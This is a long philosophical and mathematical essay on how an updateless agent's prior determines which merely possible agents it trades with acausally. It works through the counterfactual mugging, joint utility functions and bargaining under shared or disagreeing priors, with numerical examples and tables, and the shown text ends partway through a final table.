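# How the choice of prior decides which merely possible agents count as trade partners

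## How an agent can deal with partners who exist only in its prior

Decision theory is about how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The usual approach is to represent the agent's uncertainty as probabilities over possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to those worlds before it considers any evidence. On most theories, the agent then updates by dropping the worlds that the evidence rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that works this way is called updateful.

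An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, even after it has learned which world is actual. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. The agent may therefore give something up in the actual world because its policy brings a benefit in a world that had some probability in the prior but turned out not to exist. If an agent in that other world has a policy of returning the favour, the two are trading in a sense, although they can never meet and at most one of them exists. So the prior determines which merely possible agents count as partners and how much the agent will give up in trade with each.

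### Choosing a policy from the prior

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how choosing a policy can differ from choosing an act. A predictor offers an agent a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the transparent one. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, the agent should take both boxes, since nothing it does now can change their contents. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer contrast this with the *ex ante* point of view, from which the best policy is the one the agent would have wanted to commit to at some hypothetical time before it faced the problem. That policy is to take only the opaque box. Even if the predictor is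 right just 75% of the time, it has an expected value of $750,000, against $251,000 for taking both.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) turned this point of view into a procedure, which became known as updateless decision theory. The algorithm has a fixed list of programs, each a candidate for what the world is, and a weight for each program. When it receives an input, it works out how every program would run for each output it could return, then returns the output with the best weighted total. It never sets a program's weight to zero, but programs in which the output makes no difference don't affect the comparison.

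An updateless agent still uses evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent must state, before each draw, how probable a red ball is. The policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out is to report the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also what an agent who updates would report. The two kinds of agent act differently only where an action in one world has consequences in another, usually because somebody there has predicted the action.

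An older philosophical literature discusses a related ability, binding oneself in advance to a plan. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, one after another, and she will lose her place in Eden if she accepts infinitely many of them. Each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units of utility worse off than if she had refused every one. If she could have bound herself, she would have settled on some finite number at the start. But Meacham points out that if Newcomb's predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, binding can't help a causal decision theorist, because she never had a chance to make a commitment that could influence the prediction. An updateless agent acts as if it had bound itself from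 the standpoint of its prior, whether or not it ever occupied that standpoint. A deal with someone who might have existed in its place would have to rest on this kind of commitment.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard test case. Omega, a predictor that the agent knows is honest and reliable, has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Nothing else depends on the agent's answer, and the two will never meet again.

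An updateful agent refuses to pay because it knows that the coin landed tails, so paying costs $100 and brings nothing. An updateless agent compares policies by a prior in which heads and tails each have probability 1/2. Under that prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so the updateless agent pays.

How far can the probability of heads fall before the policy stops being worthwhile? Write q for the prior probability of heads and suppose that utility is proportional to money. Paying is the better policy when

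q × 10,000 > (1 − q) × 100,

that is, when q is greater than 100/10,100, or 1/101. Below that, the updateless agent keeps its money just as the updateful one does. The evidence that the coin has landed tails plays no part in the comparison; the payoffs and the prior do all the work.

The payment does not benefit the agent who makes it. Demski (2018), in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, uses this fact to distinguish what he calls all-upside and mixed-upside cases. In all-upside cases, updateless reasoning is better for the agent in the very situation it is in. The example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before it chooses. If it uses that knowledge, it will take both boxes and find the opaque box empty, because the predictor foresaw its choice. If it reasons without the knowledge, it ends up richer. The counterfactual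 mugging is a mixed-upside case. The benefit goes to another possible self, one that the paying agent no longer believes in, and whether the policy has a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. A trade with a merely possible partner is also mixed-upside, so the choice of prior matters much more here than in Newcomb's problem.

The usual argument for paying is that an agent who considered such offers beforehand would want to be the sort of agent who pays, and would make itself one if it could. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, accepts this for an agent who thinks of it in time, but not for one who first hears of the mugging after the coin has landed. An agent changes its way of deciding in order to profit, and by then it can't. Armstrong compares this to an Omega whose "coin" is the question whether 17 × 19 equals 323. The agent may be briefly unsure of the product, but it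 seems perverse to commit to paying because of that when it could just do the multiplication. The argument for paying is weaker still when the partner would have existed only if the agent had not. Armstrong likens that offer to insurance against non-existence, which always arrives too late because the agent was never in a position to make the deal early.

I don't think this refutes updatelessness, because "profit" here is measured by the updated probabilities, which an agent that is updateless from the start has no reason to use.

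It does show that the argument from self-modification supports only the deals an agent could have foreseen. It is also not obvious that updateless agents would remain updateless. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) knew of no theorem showing that they would. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results, for several versions of updateless decision theory, on when expected utility maximisers keep their own properties over time.

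An agent can also reach the same behaviour without caring about worlds it has ruled out. Suppose Omega predicts by simulating the agent, and the simulation also hears that the coin landed tails. Then an agent who hears this cannot tell whether it is the real agent on tails or the simulated one on heads. If each world contains exactly one agent who hears the request, hearing it favours neither world, and the probability of being the simulation is still q. An agent that reasons causally should then pay under the same condition as before, q > 1/101. Cooper and colleagues study this strategy in general and prove that, under certain conditions, causal decision theory combined with suitable beliefs about where one is allows the *ex ante* optimal policy. They also find cases where the prediction jumps abruptly as the agent's policy changes, and where no reasonable beliefs of this kind always allow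 the optimal policy. Where the strategy works, the agent thinks it may be in the other world, so that world is no longer merely possible from its point of view.

### A deal between two possible agents

In the mugging, the payer and the beneficiary are versions of one agent. Acausal trade, the more general case, is an exchange between agents who cannot interact, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. Suppose agent A exists in one possible world and agent B in another, and only one of the worlds is actual. Each cares somewhat about what happens in the other's world. A can give up c in its own world to produce something there worth g to B, and B can give up d in its own world to produce something there worth h to A. Each gives only if it predicts that the other would.

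Let r be the prior odds, the probability of B's world divided by that of A's, and suppose for now that the two agents share them. (If their priors differ, each puts its own odds into its own condition.) A loses c in its own world and gains h in a world r times as probable, so the deal suits A *ex ante* if rh > c. B gains g in A's world and loses d in its own, so the deal suits B if g > rd. Both conditions hold when

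c/h < r < g/d.

With c = d = 1 and g = h = 3, the odds of B's world to A's must lie between 1/3 and 3. If B's world is less than a third as probable as A's, the benefit to A is too unlikely to justify what A gives up. If it is more than three times as probable, the same is true for B. On these fixed terms, the prior excludes possible agents whose worlds are much less or much more probable than A's.

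The exclusion comes from the fixed terms, however. Let B give t units for each unit that A gives, with costs and benefits growing in proportion. A now needs t to be above c/(hr), and B needs it to be below g/(dr). There is room between the two limits whenever gh > cd, and r has dropped out of that condition altogether. With the same numbers as before:

| Prior odds r | Does one unit for one unit suit both? | A needs t above | B needs t below |
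|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | No | 33⅓ | 300 |
| 1 | Yes | 1/3 | 3 |
| 100 | No | 1/300 | 3/100 |

An agent in an improbable world can still trade for help from an agent in a probable one, but it has to offer a great deal for very little help. How much it must offer depends on the probabilities the prior assigns to the two worlds.

The prior sets only a range of exchange rates, and in this example the highest is always nine times the lowest. The agents still need a way to settle on one rate within that range. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suggests that agents who cannot negotiate might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If r is 1/100 and each agent has ten units to spend, B gives all ten under that solution and A gives one sixth of a unit, a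 rate of 60 to 1. The solution depends on what is assumed to happen without a deal. Treutlein shows that if the parties measure their gains from a point at which each threatens the other, some can end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals.

A limited budget or a fixed cost can still exclude a partner. Take r = 1/100 again, with ten units in B's world. If A can give only whole units, it would need at least 33⅓ units from B in return for one, which is more than B has, so no deal is possible. If A can give fractions, a deal is possible but tiny. If B gives 100 units for each unit from A, B's ten units buy a tenth of a unit, and A's gain, measured in units of its own world, is 10 × 3/100 − 0.1 = 0.2. Even if B gives 300 units for each unit from A, which leaves B with no gain, A gains less than 0.27. So if A must spend half a unit to work out what B wants and would do, A does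 better to ignore B on any terms B would accept.

The main practical obstacle is probably the difficulty of prediction. *Counterfactual trade* (owencb, 2015) notes that it is very hard to predict how likely different worlds are, or whether the agents in them would predict one's own. It proposes that agents trade across scenarios that each side finds easy to imagine, such as the one in which their positions are reversed. A commenter objected that nobody can trade with a figment of their own imagination. owencb replied that the partners might be real people elsewhere in a large multiverse, or that acting as if one traded with imagined people might be a workable rule for cooperating with real ones. Neither reply covers a partner who exists nowhere. Armstrong likewise counts deals with worlds that do exist, and that the agent cares about, as ordinary acausal trade. If the partner doesn't exist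 anywhere, the case for trading depends entirely on updatelessness.

The calculation so far assumes that each further unit costs and yields the same as the last. Treutlein models trade with diminishing returns, in a setting that is not fully updateless: many agents live in separate parts of a large universe, they start from a common prior, and each weighs the others by its beliefs after learning its own type, meaning its values and situation. There are two types with equal resources. As each becomes less confident that other agents are of the other type, trade shrinks, but how fast depends on how returns diminish. Treutlein's formulas give these figures:

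| Belief in the other type | Square-root returns: share of utility going to the other type | Square-root returns: gain from trade | Logarithmic returns: share of utility going to the other type | Logarithmic returns: gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 24% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9% | 9% |

The logarithmic columns assume a budget of a billion units. With square-root returns, the amount a partner gets shrinks quickly as the partner becomes less probable, but it never reaches zero. With logarithmic returns, trade declines far more slowly, then stops once the belief in the other type falls below one divided by the budget. That threshold is one in a hundred for a budget of 100 and one in a billion for a budget of a billion. The cut-off arises because the first unit spent on anyone's goals yields nothing in this model, so an agent has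 to spend more than one unit on a partner to achieve anything. Agents with larger budgets can therefore trade with less probable partners.

### Arbitrariness and manipulation

Any deal of this kind raises two questions. Is it arbitrary, meaning that it depends on a feature of the prior that the agent has no good reason to prefer to the alternatives? And who can manipulate it by influencing either the prior or the agent's view of what the prior implies?

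The charge of arbitrariness can be raised even against the counterfactual mugging, where the coin is fair and everyone agrees on 1/2. An agent who has just learned that the coin landed tails no longer assigns heads a probability of 1/2, so, as Demski (2024) notes, whoever applies updateless decision theory to the story has to construct a prior in which the toss is still open. (On the usual assumptions, an agent with that prior would also keep paying if Omega came back every week about the same toss.) *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (MBlume, 2009) illustrates the difficulty by replacing the coin with a marble in an urn, either red or blue. The agent's estimate of the colour has gone up and down over years of gathering evidence, and a prediction market has been tracking the same question. When Omega reveals that the marble is blue and asks for payment, it is unclear which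 of these probabilities the agent should use.

How much the choice of prior matters depends on the stakes. With $100 against $10,000, any prior that gives the winning side more than 1/101 leads to the same decision, so most disputes about the prior make no difference. MBlume sets the payment and the prize at equal utility, which puts the threshold at 1/2, so even a tiny difference between priors can reverse the decision. In the two-agent deal, B can be a partner under two different priors but owe a different amount, t, under each. For example, doubling the odds of B's world from 1 to 2 moves the acceptable range for t from between 1/3 and 3 to between 1/6 and 3/2.

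By the same arithmetic, B gets better terms and A gets worse ones as the shared prior gives more weight to B's world, so each would want to interfere with the prior. Neither can change a prior that is already in place, but someone might be able to by acting before it is set or by affecting how the agent works out what its prior was.

A cruder way to manipulate the agent is to lie to it, without changing its prior. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest, but a stranger who tells the same story may be lying. Suppose the prior gives probability s to an honest Omega with a fair coin, and the rest to a swindler who always reports tails and never pays anyone. A policy of paying then gains $10,000 with probability s/2 and loses $100 otherwise, so paying is worthwhile if s exceeds 2/101, or about 2%. If the promised prize is $1,000,000, the threshold falls to about one in 5,000. A swindler can therefore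 make up for being less credible by promising more, unless the agent's prior gives larger promises a correspondingly smaller chance of being honest.

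## An agent that might have been created with other values

In the counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays and the possible self who benefits want the same thing. In a 2017 series of posts on acausal trade, Armstrong considers a case in which they don't. Omega tells an agent that it had a 50-50 chance of coming into existence with "radically different and stupid" values, V′, instead of its actual values, V. Does the agent have any reason to promote V′?

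Armstrong thinks not, but he describes a pre-existence deal under which the answer would be yes. All possible agents, including those that will never exist, agree to maximise one joint utility function that weights each set of values by a prior. Whichever agent comes to exist then follows the joint function and ignores the fact that it exists and the others don't. If the prior assigned 1/2 each to V and V′, the agent would give them equal weight in everything it did.

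### How the joint function gets its weights

Armstrong pictures each utility function as a disembodied soul and lets the souls negotiate before the universe begins. They could give every utility function equal weight. But then an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would count as much as one that was almost certain to exist, and its weight would drop abruptly to nothing when its chance reached zero. To avoid the jump, Armstrong weights each utility by the probability that its holder exists. For two agents with utilities u₁ and u₂ and probabilities p₁ and p₂, the joint function is

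p₁u₁ + p₂u₂.

Agent 1, if it exists, keeps helping agent 2 until one more unit of u₂ would mean giving up p₂/p₁ units of u₁. When only one of the two agents can exist, this ratio is again the prior odds.

The souls might instead care about the outcome only if they come to exist. Armstrong models this by multiplying each utility by one if its holder ever exists and by zero otherwise. The utilities can then be summed without further weights. Agent 1 knows that it exists, so it values a gain to agent 2 in proportion to the probability that agent 2 also exists. If each exists with probability 1/4, independently of the other, each helps until giving the other one more unit would mean giving up a quarter of a unit itself. Under the pre-existence deal, it would keep helping until it had to give up a full unit. As existence becomes less probable, there are fewer partners and each gives less, which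 Armstrong calls the double decrease. If the two agents can't both exist, agent 1 gives nothing. A merely possible partner therefore gets something only if the souls want their values promoted even in a universe where they never exist.

### Three value systems under two priors

Suppose that exactly one agent will come into existence, with 100 units of resources, and that it will value only gardens, only libraries or only telescopes. Each possible agent cares how much of its favourite thing the actual world contains, even if that agent is never created. One prior gives the garden, library and telescope agents probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

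If utility is the logarithm of the resources used, each doubling of resources adds the same utility. The joint function is then the sum of pᵢ ln xᵢ, where xᵢ is the amount of resources given to goal i and pᵢ is the prior weight of that value system. One more unit for goal i adds about pᵢ/xᵢ. At the best split, an extra unit adds the same amount for every goal, so these ratios must be equal. Since the resources add up to 100, xᵢ = 100pᵢ, and each value system gets a share equal to its prior weight.

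If utility is linear and a unit of resources produces the same amount of it for every goal, each extra unit given to goal i adds its weight, pᵢ, no matter how much the goal already has. All the resources therefore go to the goal with the largest weight.

| Prior (gardens, libraries, telescopes) | Units for each with logarithmic utilities | Units for each with linear utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 50, 30, 20 | 100, 0, 0 |
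| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 10, 30, 60 | 0, 0, 100 |

The split is the same whichever agent comes to exist. Under the second prior, an agent who values only gardens spends 90 of its 100 units on other things if utilities are logarithmic, and all 100 on telescopes if they are linear. With logarithmic utilities, an error of one percentage point in the prior shifts one unit of resources. With linear utilities, the same error usually changes nothing, but it can shift the whole budget from one value system to another when the two are nearly tied.

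The souls would accept these terms if they had logarithmic utilities. We assume that one unit goes to each goal whatever the agent does, which keeps the logarithms finite. Without a deal, the telescope soul under the first prior has a 0.2 chance of 98 units and otherwise gets one, for an expected utility of 0.92. The deal guarantees it 20 units, for a utility of 3.00. The deal also raises the garden soul's expected utility from 2.29 to 3.91 and the library soul's from 1.38 to 3.40. All three gain under the second prior too.

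With linear utilities, the three souls could expect 50, 30 and 20 units under the first prior if each agent spent everything on its own goal. Maximizing the joint function gives them 100, 0 and 0 instead. This raises the function's value from 38 to 50, but the library and telescope souls lose everything they could have expected. No other terms would help, because the expected total is 100 units under any arrangement, so one soul can gain only what another loses. Treutlein holds that every party to a compromise, including an updateless agent, must gain by its own prior beliefs. By that standard, two of the three souls would refuse this transfer.

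The parties nevertheless have a good reason to maximise some common function. Treutlein proves that if each party's contributions simply add up, and the trade-offs are smooth, parties who maximise different weighted sums miss some of the possible gains. Suppose again that utilities are logarithmic, and that the garden agent would split its budget 50, 30, 20 while the telescope agent would split its own 10, 30, 60. If their worlds are equally probable, both gain when the garden agent moves one unit from gardens to telescopes and the telescope agent moves one the other way. Utility from gardens falls by about 1/50 in the garden agent's world and rises by about 1/10 in the telescope agent's, while utility from telescopes rises by about 1/20 in the first and falls by about 1/60 in the second. The proof doesn't determine which common weights to use, and the linear case suggests that prior probabilities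 are not always the right ones.

### Why the deal also needs a common scale

A utility function represents an agent's preferences between gambles. Multiplying it by a positive number does not change those preferences, but it does change the joint function. Multiplying u₃ by k turns the term p₃u₃ into kp₃u₃, which has the same effect as multiplying the prior weight p₃ by k.

Under the first prior, for example, tripling the telescope utility changes the weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. With logarithmic utilities, the shares become about 36%, 21% and 43%. With linear utilities, the whole budget moves from gardens to telescopes. If we also divide the garden utility by five, the weights become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the same as under the second prior, even though the probabilities have not changed.

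Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, discusses the same difficulty for someone who wants to satisfy everybody's goals from behind a veil of ignorance, where people forget who they are. They need a probability of being each individual and a scale for each individual's utility. The calculation multiplies the two together, which makes them look like one problem, but Garrabrant thinks the probabilities are closer to an empirical matter and finds no direct way to settle the scales. Without a way to settle them, the procedure is open to a utility monster like Cookie Monster, who gets so much utility from each cookie that nearly all resources should go to baking for him.

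Identical agents don't face this problem in the same form, since they will all reach the same decision. Agents who differ can disagree about who should get most of the gains, so the theory in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) is incomplete without an agreed method of dividing them. One candidate method scales every utility function to have the same variance across the available outcomes. Treutlein objects with a two-player example in which the variances are already equal, so the rule counts both utilities equally. Maximizing the total then requires player 1 to give up one unit so that player 2 gains three, and player 1 gets nothing in return.

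Garrabrant's proposal doesn't require a choice of scale for each party's utility. It takes the logarithm of each party's expected utility, weights it by the probability of being that party, and maximises the total. This is a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution. Tripling a party's utility only adds the constant ln 3 to its logarithm, so the choice stays the same. In the linear example under the first prior, if each soul counts a world without any of its favourite things as zero, the rule gives the three souls 50, 30 and 20 expected units. They would get the same amounts if every agent spent its whole budget on itself, so no agent needs to sacrifice anything for a merely possible partner.

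The rule still needs a zero point for each party, which gives parties a new way to manipulate the outcome. If the telescope soul could establish that ten units were its due before bargaining began, its expected share would rise from 20 to 28. A party now gains by exaggerating what it would have had anyway, whereas under the weighted sum it gains by exaggerating how intensely it cares. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Charlie Steiner doubts that the veil of ignorance offers a neutral standpoint. Humans are physical systems, and which utility function describes them best depends on one's modelling assumptions. Steiner suggests that an agent could smuggle knowledge of itself behind the veil by adopting assumptions that single out agents like itself.

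### Insurance against never existing

Armstrong compared the pre-existence deal to insurance that always arrives too late. An agent has values V from the moment it exists, so it never stands to gain by agreeing. If somebody had simulated both possible agents beforehand, the simulations could have struck a profitable bargain. An agent unsure whether it was one of those simulations might have reason to honour the bargain, but an agent that knew it was not a simulation would gain nothing from it.

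Refusal is also stable, because an agent who refuses the pre-existence deal never finds a reason to reconsider. By contrast, a causal decision theorist who expects to meet Newcomb's problem will want to change how it decides. Armstrong argues that even if some abstract principle required ideally rational agents to accept the deal, humans are not such agents and need not accept it, nor do the agents they create need to.

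An agent that is updateless from the start can answer, as in the mugging, that it doesn't measure profit by updated probabilities. But that answer doesn't fully justify adopting the joint function. An updateless agent with values V ranks policies by how well they promote V across all the worlds in its prior. It will spend resources on V′ if doing so is correlated with a V′ agent spending resources on V in another world, which is the two-agent deal of the previous section. It can make this deal without treating its own values as undecided. To adopt the joint function for its own sake, an agent must set aside its knowledge of what it values as well as its knowledge of which world is actual, and that needs a separate argument.

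Armstrong allows two exceptions. In one, a large network of agents has committed to the joint function and to enforcing it, so an agent may benefit in the ordinary way from following it. Under the second prior, with logarithmic utilities, a garden agent that follows the function gives up 90 units of spending on gardens, and it would gain overall if the network's help brought in more than that. The same reasoning would apply to any prior the network chose to enforce, so whoever sets the network's terms also decides which merely possible agents its members must serve.

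A network of agents who can't interact would have trouble enforcing anything on an unusual member, though. As Armstrong points out in another post of the series, causally disconnected agents know one another only statistically. They may have estimated how often life evolves and what it tends to want, but they know nothing about any particular individual. Suppose humanity puts one person in charge of all its resources, and this person, by coincidence, reasons quite differently from everyone else. That person can refuse to trade without affecting how distant agents treat humanity. Humanity can't get this benefit by picking an eccentric on purpose, because the choice would then no longer be so unlikely.

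The other exception covers worlds that exist and that the agent cares about. If modal realism, the doctrine that all possible worlds are real, were true, the exception would also cover worlds in which the agent never existed. Armstrong sees no philosophical difference between those worlds and causally disconnected parts of our own world.

### Adopting the weighted sum before any observation

If an agent that knows its values is too late to take out the insurance, perhaps it could do so before it learns them. This suggestion comes from a comment on *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility* (Skalse 2018), which describes two copies of a program whose goal is to gain resources. Each copy tries to enrich itself, so in effect they optimise different utility functions despite having the same code. The commenter, cousin_it, replied that a very smart agent wouldn't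 let this happen. At start-up, before observing anything, it would replace its selfish goal with a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, weighting each by the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

Skalse thought this argument proved too much. Any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate when conflict would leave them worse off than enforcing cooperation would, so the same argument would imply that very intelligent agents rarely have different utility functions. cousin_it answered that copies are a special case. They reason identically until their observations diverge, so adopting the sum of their utility functions is hardly a trade, while nobody could yet formalise trade between agents with different source code. Chris van Merwijk objected on practical grounds that an agent might need an external device to rewrite itself, and so have to make observations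 first, or might not know that it had copies. cousin_it agreed that the point was mostly about idealised updateless agents.

Even for idealised agents, the reply doesn't apply to Armstrong's case. Skalse's program starts without information about whose resources it is supposed to increase. An agent with V written into its code is never in that position, though one that loaded its values from a file after starting up might be. More importantly, the two copies of Skalse's program exist in the same world. If only one copy would ever run, the other would have no resources whatever the running copy did, so the running copy would maximise the weighted sum by keeping everything. The sum can favour a merely possible agent only if that agent's utility depends on what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist, as it does for agents that value gardens or telescopes wherever those exist.

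It is also unclear how early the commitment must come. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a blog post from the Center on Long-Term Risk about cooperation across a multiverse, gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom turns out to be much hungrier. If they had agreed to give the hungrier one more than half before they knew which of them it would be, both could have expected to do better. The post is sceptical about extending this to a compromise between value systems, because there seems to be no true original position in which nobody knows anything about their prospects. Even people who have thought little about the matter will have some idea whether their values stand to win. If they commit because they expect to win, they can't infer that the likely losers will commit too. Whoever chooses when the parties count as having agreed can therefore bias the result.

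### Sharing a prior and finding the other agents

Armstrong bases the deal on a universal prior over possible values, but he is unsure how the agents would come to share one. Souls that never met can't have compared their probabilities, and agents that exist have no obvious way to work out what the souls would have believed. He also asks how much effort the agents should put into excluding logically impossible partners. Without a common prior, the parties may not agree on what the deal is. Treutlein names relaxing the common prior in his own model as an important area for future work.

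Even with a common prior, each agent has to work out what the others value and how to provide it. Armstrong expects simple preferences to do well because they are easier to discover and serve. Agents with different priors are also likely to think of them. CLR makes a similar point about Earth, where many people know and understand simple, elegant value systems, such as variants of utilitarianism, but only a few know the parochial ones. An agent with complicated values may therefore receive less than its prior weight entitles it to, even from partners trying to honour the deal.

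A preference can be simple to describe and still be useless for trade. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants as many named nodes as possible in a network where every node stores the name of every other. Somebody in a causally disconnected place could build another such network, but its nodes couldn't store the names in the first, so it wouldn't add to the agent's total. Agents who care about the total amount of something are much easier to trade with, because anyone anywhere can make more of it. Compatible goals also make trade easier. If one possible agent wants staples and another wants green objects, whichever of them exists can satisfy both by making green staples, with almost no extra resources. The division of the budget between gardens, libraries and telescopes depends so heavily on the prior because a unit spent on one of them does nothing for the others.

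## Two possible agents whose priors disagree

Both the two-agent deal and the joint function assumed that everyone has the same prior. But Armstrong was unsure how possible agents would come to share one, and two updateless agents could well start from different probabilities. Let r₁ be the odds of B's world to A's under A's prior, and r₂ the same odds under B's prior. As before, B gives t units for each unit that A gives. A now needs t to be above c/(hr₁), and B needs it to be below g/(dr₂), so there is an acceptable rate whenever

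r₂/r₁ < gh/(cd).

If the priors agree, the left side is 1 whatever the odds are. With the earlier numbers, c = d = 1 and g = h = 3, the right side is 9.

| A's odds, r₁ | B's odds, r₂ | A needs t above | B needs t below | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 | 3/2 | Yes |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4/3 | 3/4 | No |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 12 | Yes |

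In the third row, each agent thinks its own world is four times as probable as the other's. A wants more than 4/3 units for each unit it gives, but B will give less than 3/4 of a unit in return, so no rate is acceptable to both. In the last two rows, each agent thinks the other's world is more probable than its own. Each therefore expects to receive help in the world it considers more probable and give help in the other, which widens the range of acceptable rates.

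Treutlein's model of cooperation in a large universe contains only a mild form of this disagreement. His agents differ only in what they have learned about their own types. They share a prior that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Even this mild disagreement can shrink the gains from trade, as two of his examples with square-root returns show. If everyone agrees that three quarters of the other agents are of type 1 and a quarter are of type 2, trade raises the expected utility of type 1 by about 23% and that of type 2 by about 55%. If each type instead thinks that three quarters of the others are like itself, both gain only 5%, as in the earlier table. Treutlein doesn't work out the case where the priors themselves differ, but he expects that this could reduce the gains further or break the analysis altogether.

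### A swap that produces nothing

Disagreement can also make a deal possible. Suppose that A values only gardens and B only libraries, that each has ten units of resources and linear utility, and that exactly one of them exists. If they shared a prior, no deal would benefit both, as in the earlier linear example. But suppose that A gives B's world a probability of 2/3, while B gives A's world a probability of 2/3. They could then agree that A will spend everything on libraries and B everything on gardens. A would expect 6⅔ units of gardens instead of 3⅓, and B would expect the same improvement in libraries.

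The swap changes which world gets gardens and which gets libraries, but whichever world is actual still contains ten units of one or the other. By A's prior, B's expected libraries fall by exactly as much as A's expected gardens rise, so A must think B is making a mistake, and B must think the same of A.

The swap can be worthwhile even if much is wasted. If each agent is bad at building what the other wants and gets only six units of it from ten units of resources, A still expects four units of gardens, which is more than the 3⅓ it expects without the swap. Instead of being wasted, the other four units might go as a fee to a broker who could act in both worlds and whom both agents could predict. The broker would be certain to profit without knowing which prior was better, and could charge up to half of the resources before the agents stopped gaining from the swap. So a third party can exploit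 updateless agents whose priors disagree, even if nobody has tampered with either prior.

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the common claim that anything can happen once agents have different priors, and the price formula supports the objection. With odds of 2 and 1/2, the agents will accept a deal only if gh/(cd) is above 1/4, and a more wasteful exchange requires a larger disagreement.

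### Why economists assume a common prior

Economists usually rule out such bets by assuming that all agents' beliefs come from updating one prior on different information. Halevy (1998), in *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information*, calls the justification the Harsanyi doctrine, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. It holds that two agents with the same information and training ought to reach the same conclusions, so any difference in their probabilities must come from a difference in information. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists have been reluctant to use truly personal probabilities when they readily accept personal utility functions.

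Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, from *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), shows that under three conditions, agents with a common prior won't bet against each other even when private information leads them to different beliefs. The agents must be averse to risk, they must start from an allocation that could not have been improved for everyone before the information arrived, and it must be common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and that everyone accepts it.

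Their example is a one-dollar bet on a hidden fact. A signal from 1 to 5 gives evidence about the fact, but each trader learns only roughly which signal occurred. When it is 3, trader 1 knows only that it is 3 or 4, and trader 2 only that it is 2 or 3. Each thinks it has a 2/3 chance of winning, so naive traders would bet. But trader 2 would refuse if the signal were 1. So if trader 1 learns that the signal is 1 or 2, and trader 2 is willing to bet, the signal must be 2, which gives trader 1 only a 1/4 chance of winning. Trader 1 therefore refuses too. By the same reasoning, trader 2 refuses on learning that the signal is 4 or 5. That leaves signal 3, where the bet is exactly fair, so a slightly risk-averse trader declines it.

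Milgrom and Stokey's theorem allows traders to have partly different priors. They must agree on how likely each signal is given the facts that affect their payoffs, but they can disagree about how likely those facts are. The theorem assumes that they made every bet they wanted to make on that disagreement before the information arrived, so the disagreement causes no new trade afterward. An updateless agent always chooses as if the information had not yet arrived, so the theorem gives it no reason to turn down the swap of gardens and libraries.

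Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors*, distinguish between bets made before and after agents receive their information. Agents have no agreeable bet afterward if their updated beliefs could have come from some common prior, even a fictitious one. Ruling out a bet beforehand requires their actual priors to be essentially the same or, if each agent uses a set of priors, requires those sets to overlap.

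### The same beliefs from different priors

*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) gives an example in which updating hides a difference between priors. There are five states. Player 1 will learn whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or in {4, 5}, and player 2 will learn whether it is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4, 5}. Player 1's prior is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4), while player 2's prior gives each state 1/5.

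If player 1 learns that the state is in {1, 2, 3}, the three states have equal prior weight, so each gets 1/3. If the state is in {4, 5}, each gets 1/2. Player 1 would have had exactly the same beliefs after starting from the uniform prior. Hellman and Pintér conclude that it makes no difference to the players' later behaviour whether they really began with a common prior. (The example depends on who holds which prior. If player 2 had started from the unequal one, it would give the states in {3, 4, 5} probabilities of 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 instead of 1/3 each.)

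Their conclusion applies to updateful players. The set {1, 2, 3} has probability 1/2 under player 1's prior and 3/5 under the uniform one. Suppose the players make a bet in which player 1 pays player 2 $9 if the state is 1, 2 or 3, and player 2 pays player 1 $11 if it is 4 or 5.

| Who evaluates the bet, and by which prior | Probability of {1, 2, 3} | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, by its own prior | 1/2 | $1 |
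| Player 2, by the uniform prior | 3/5 | $1 |
| Player 1, if it had the uniform prior | 3/5 | −$1 |

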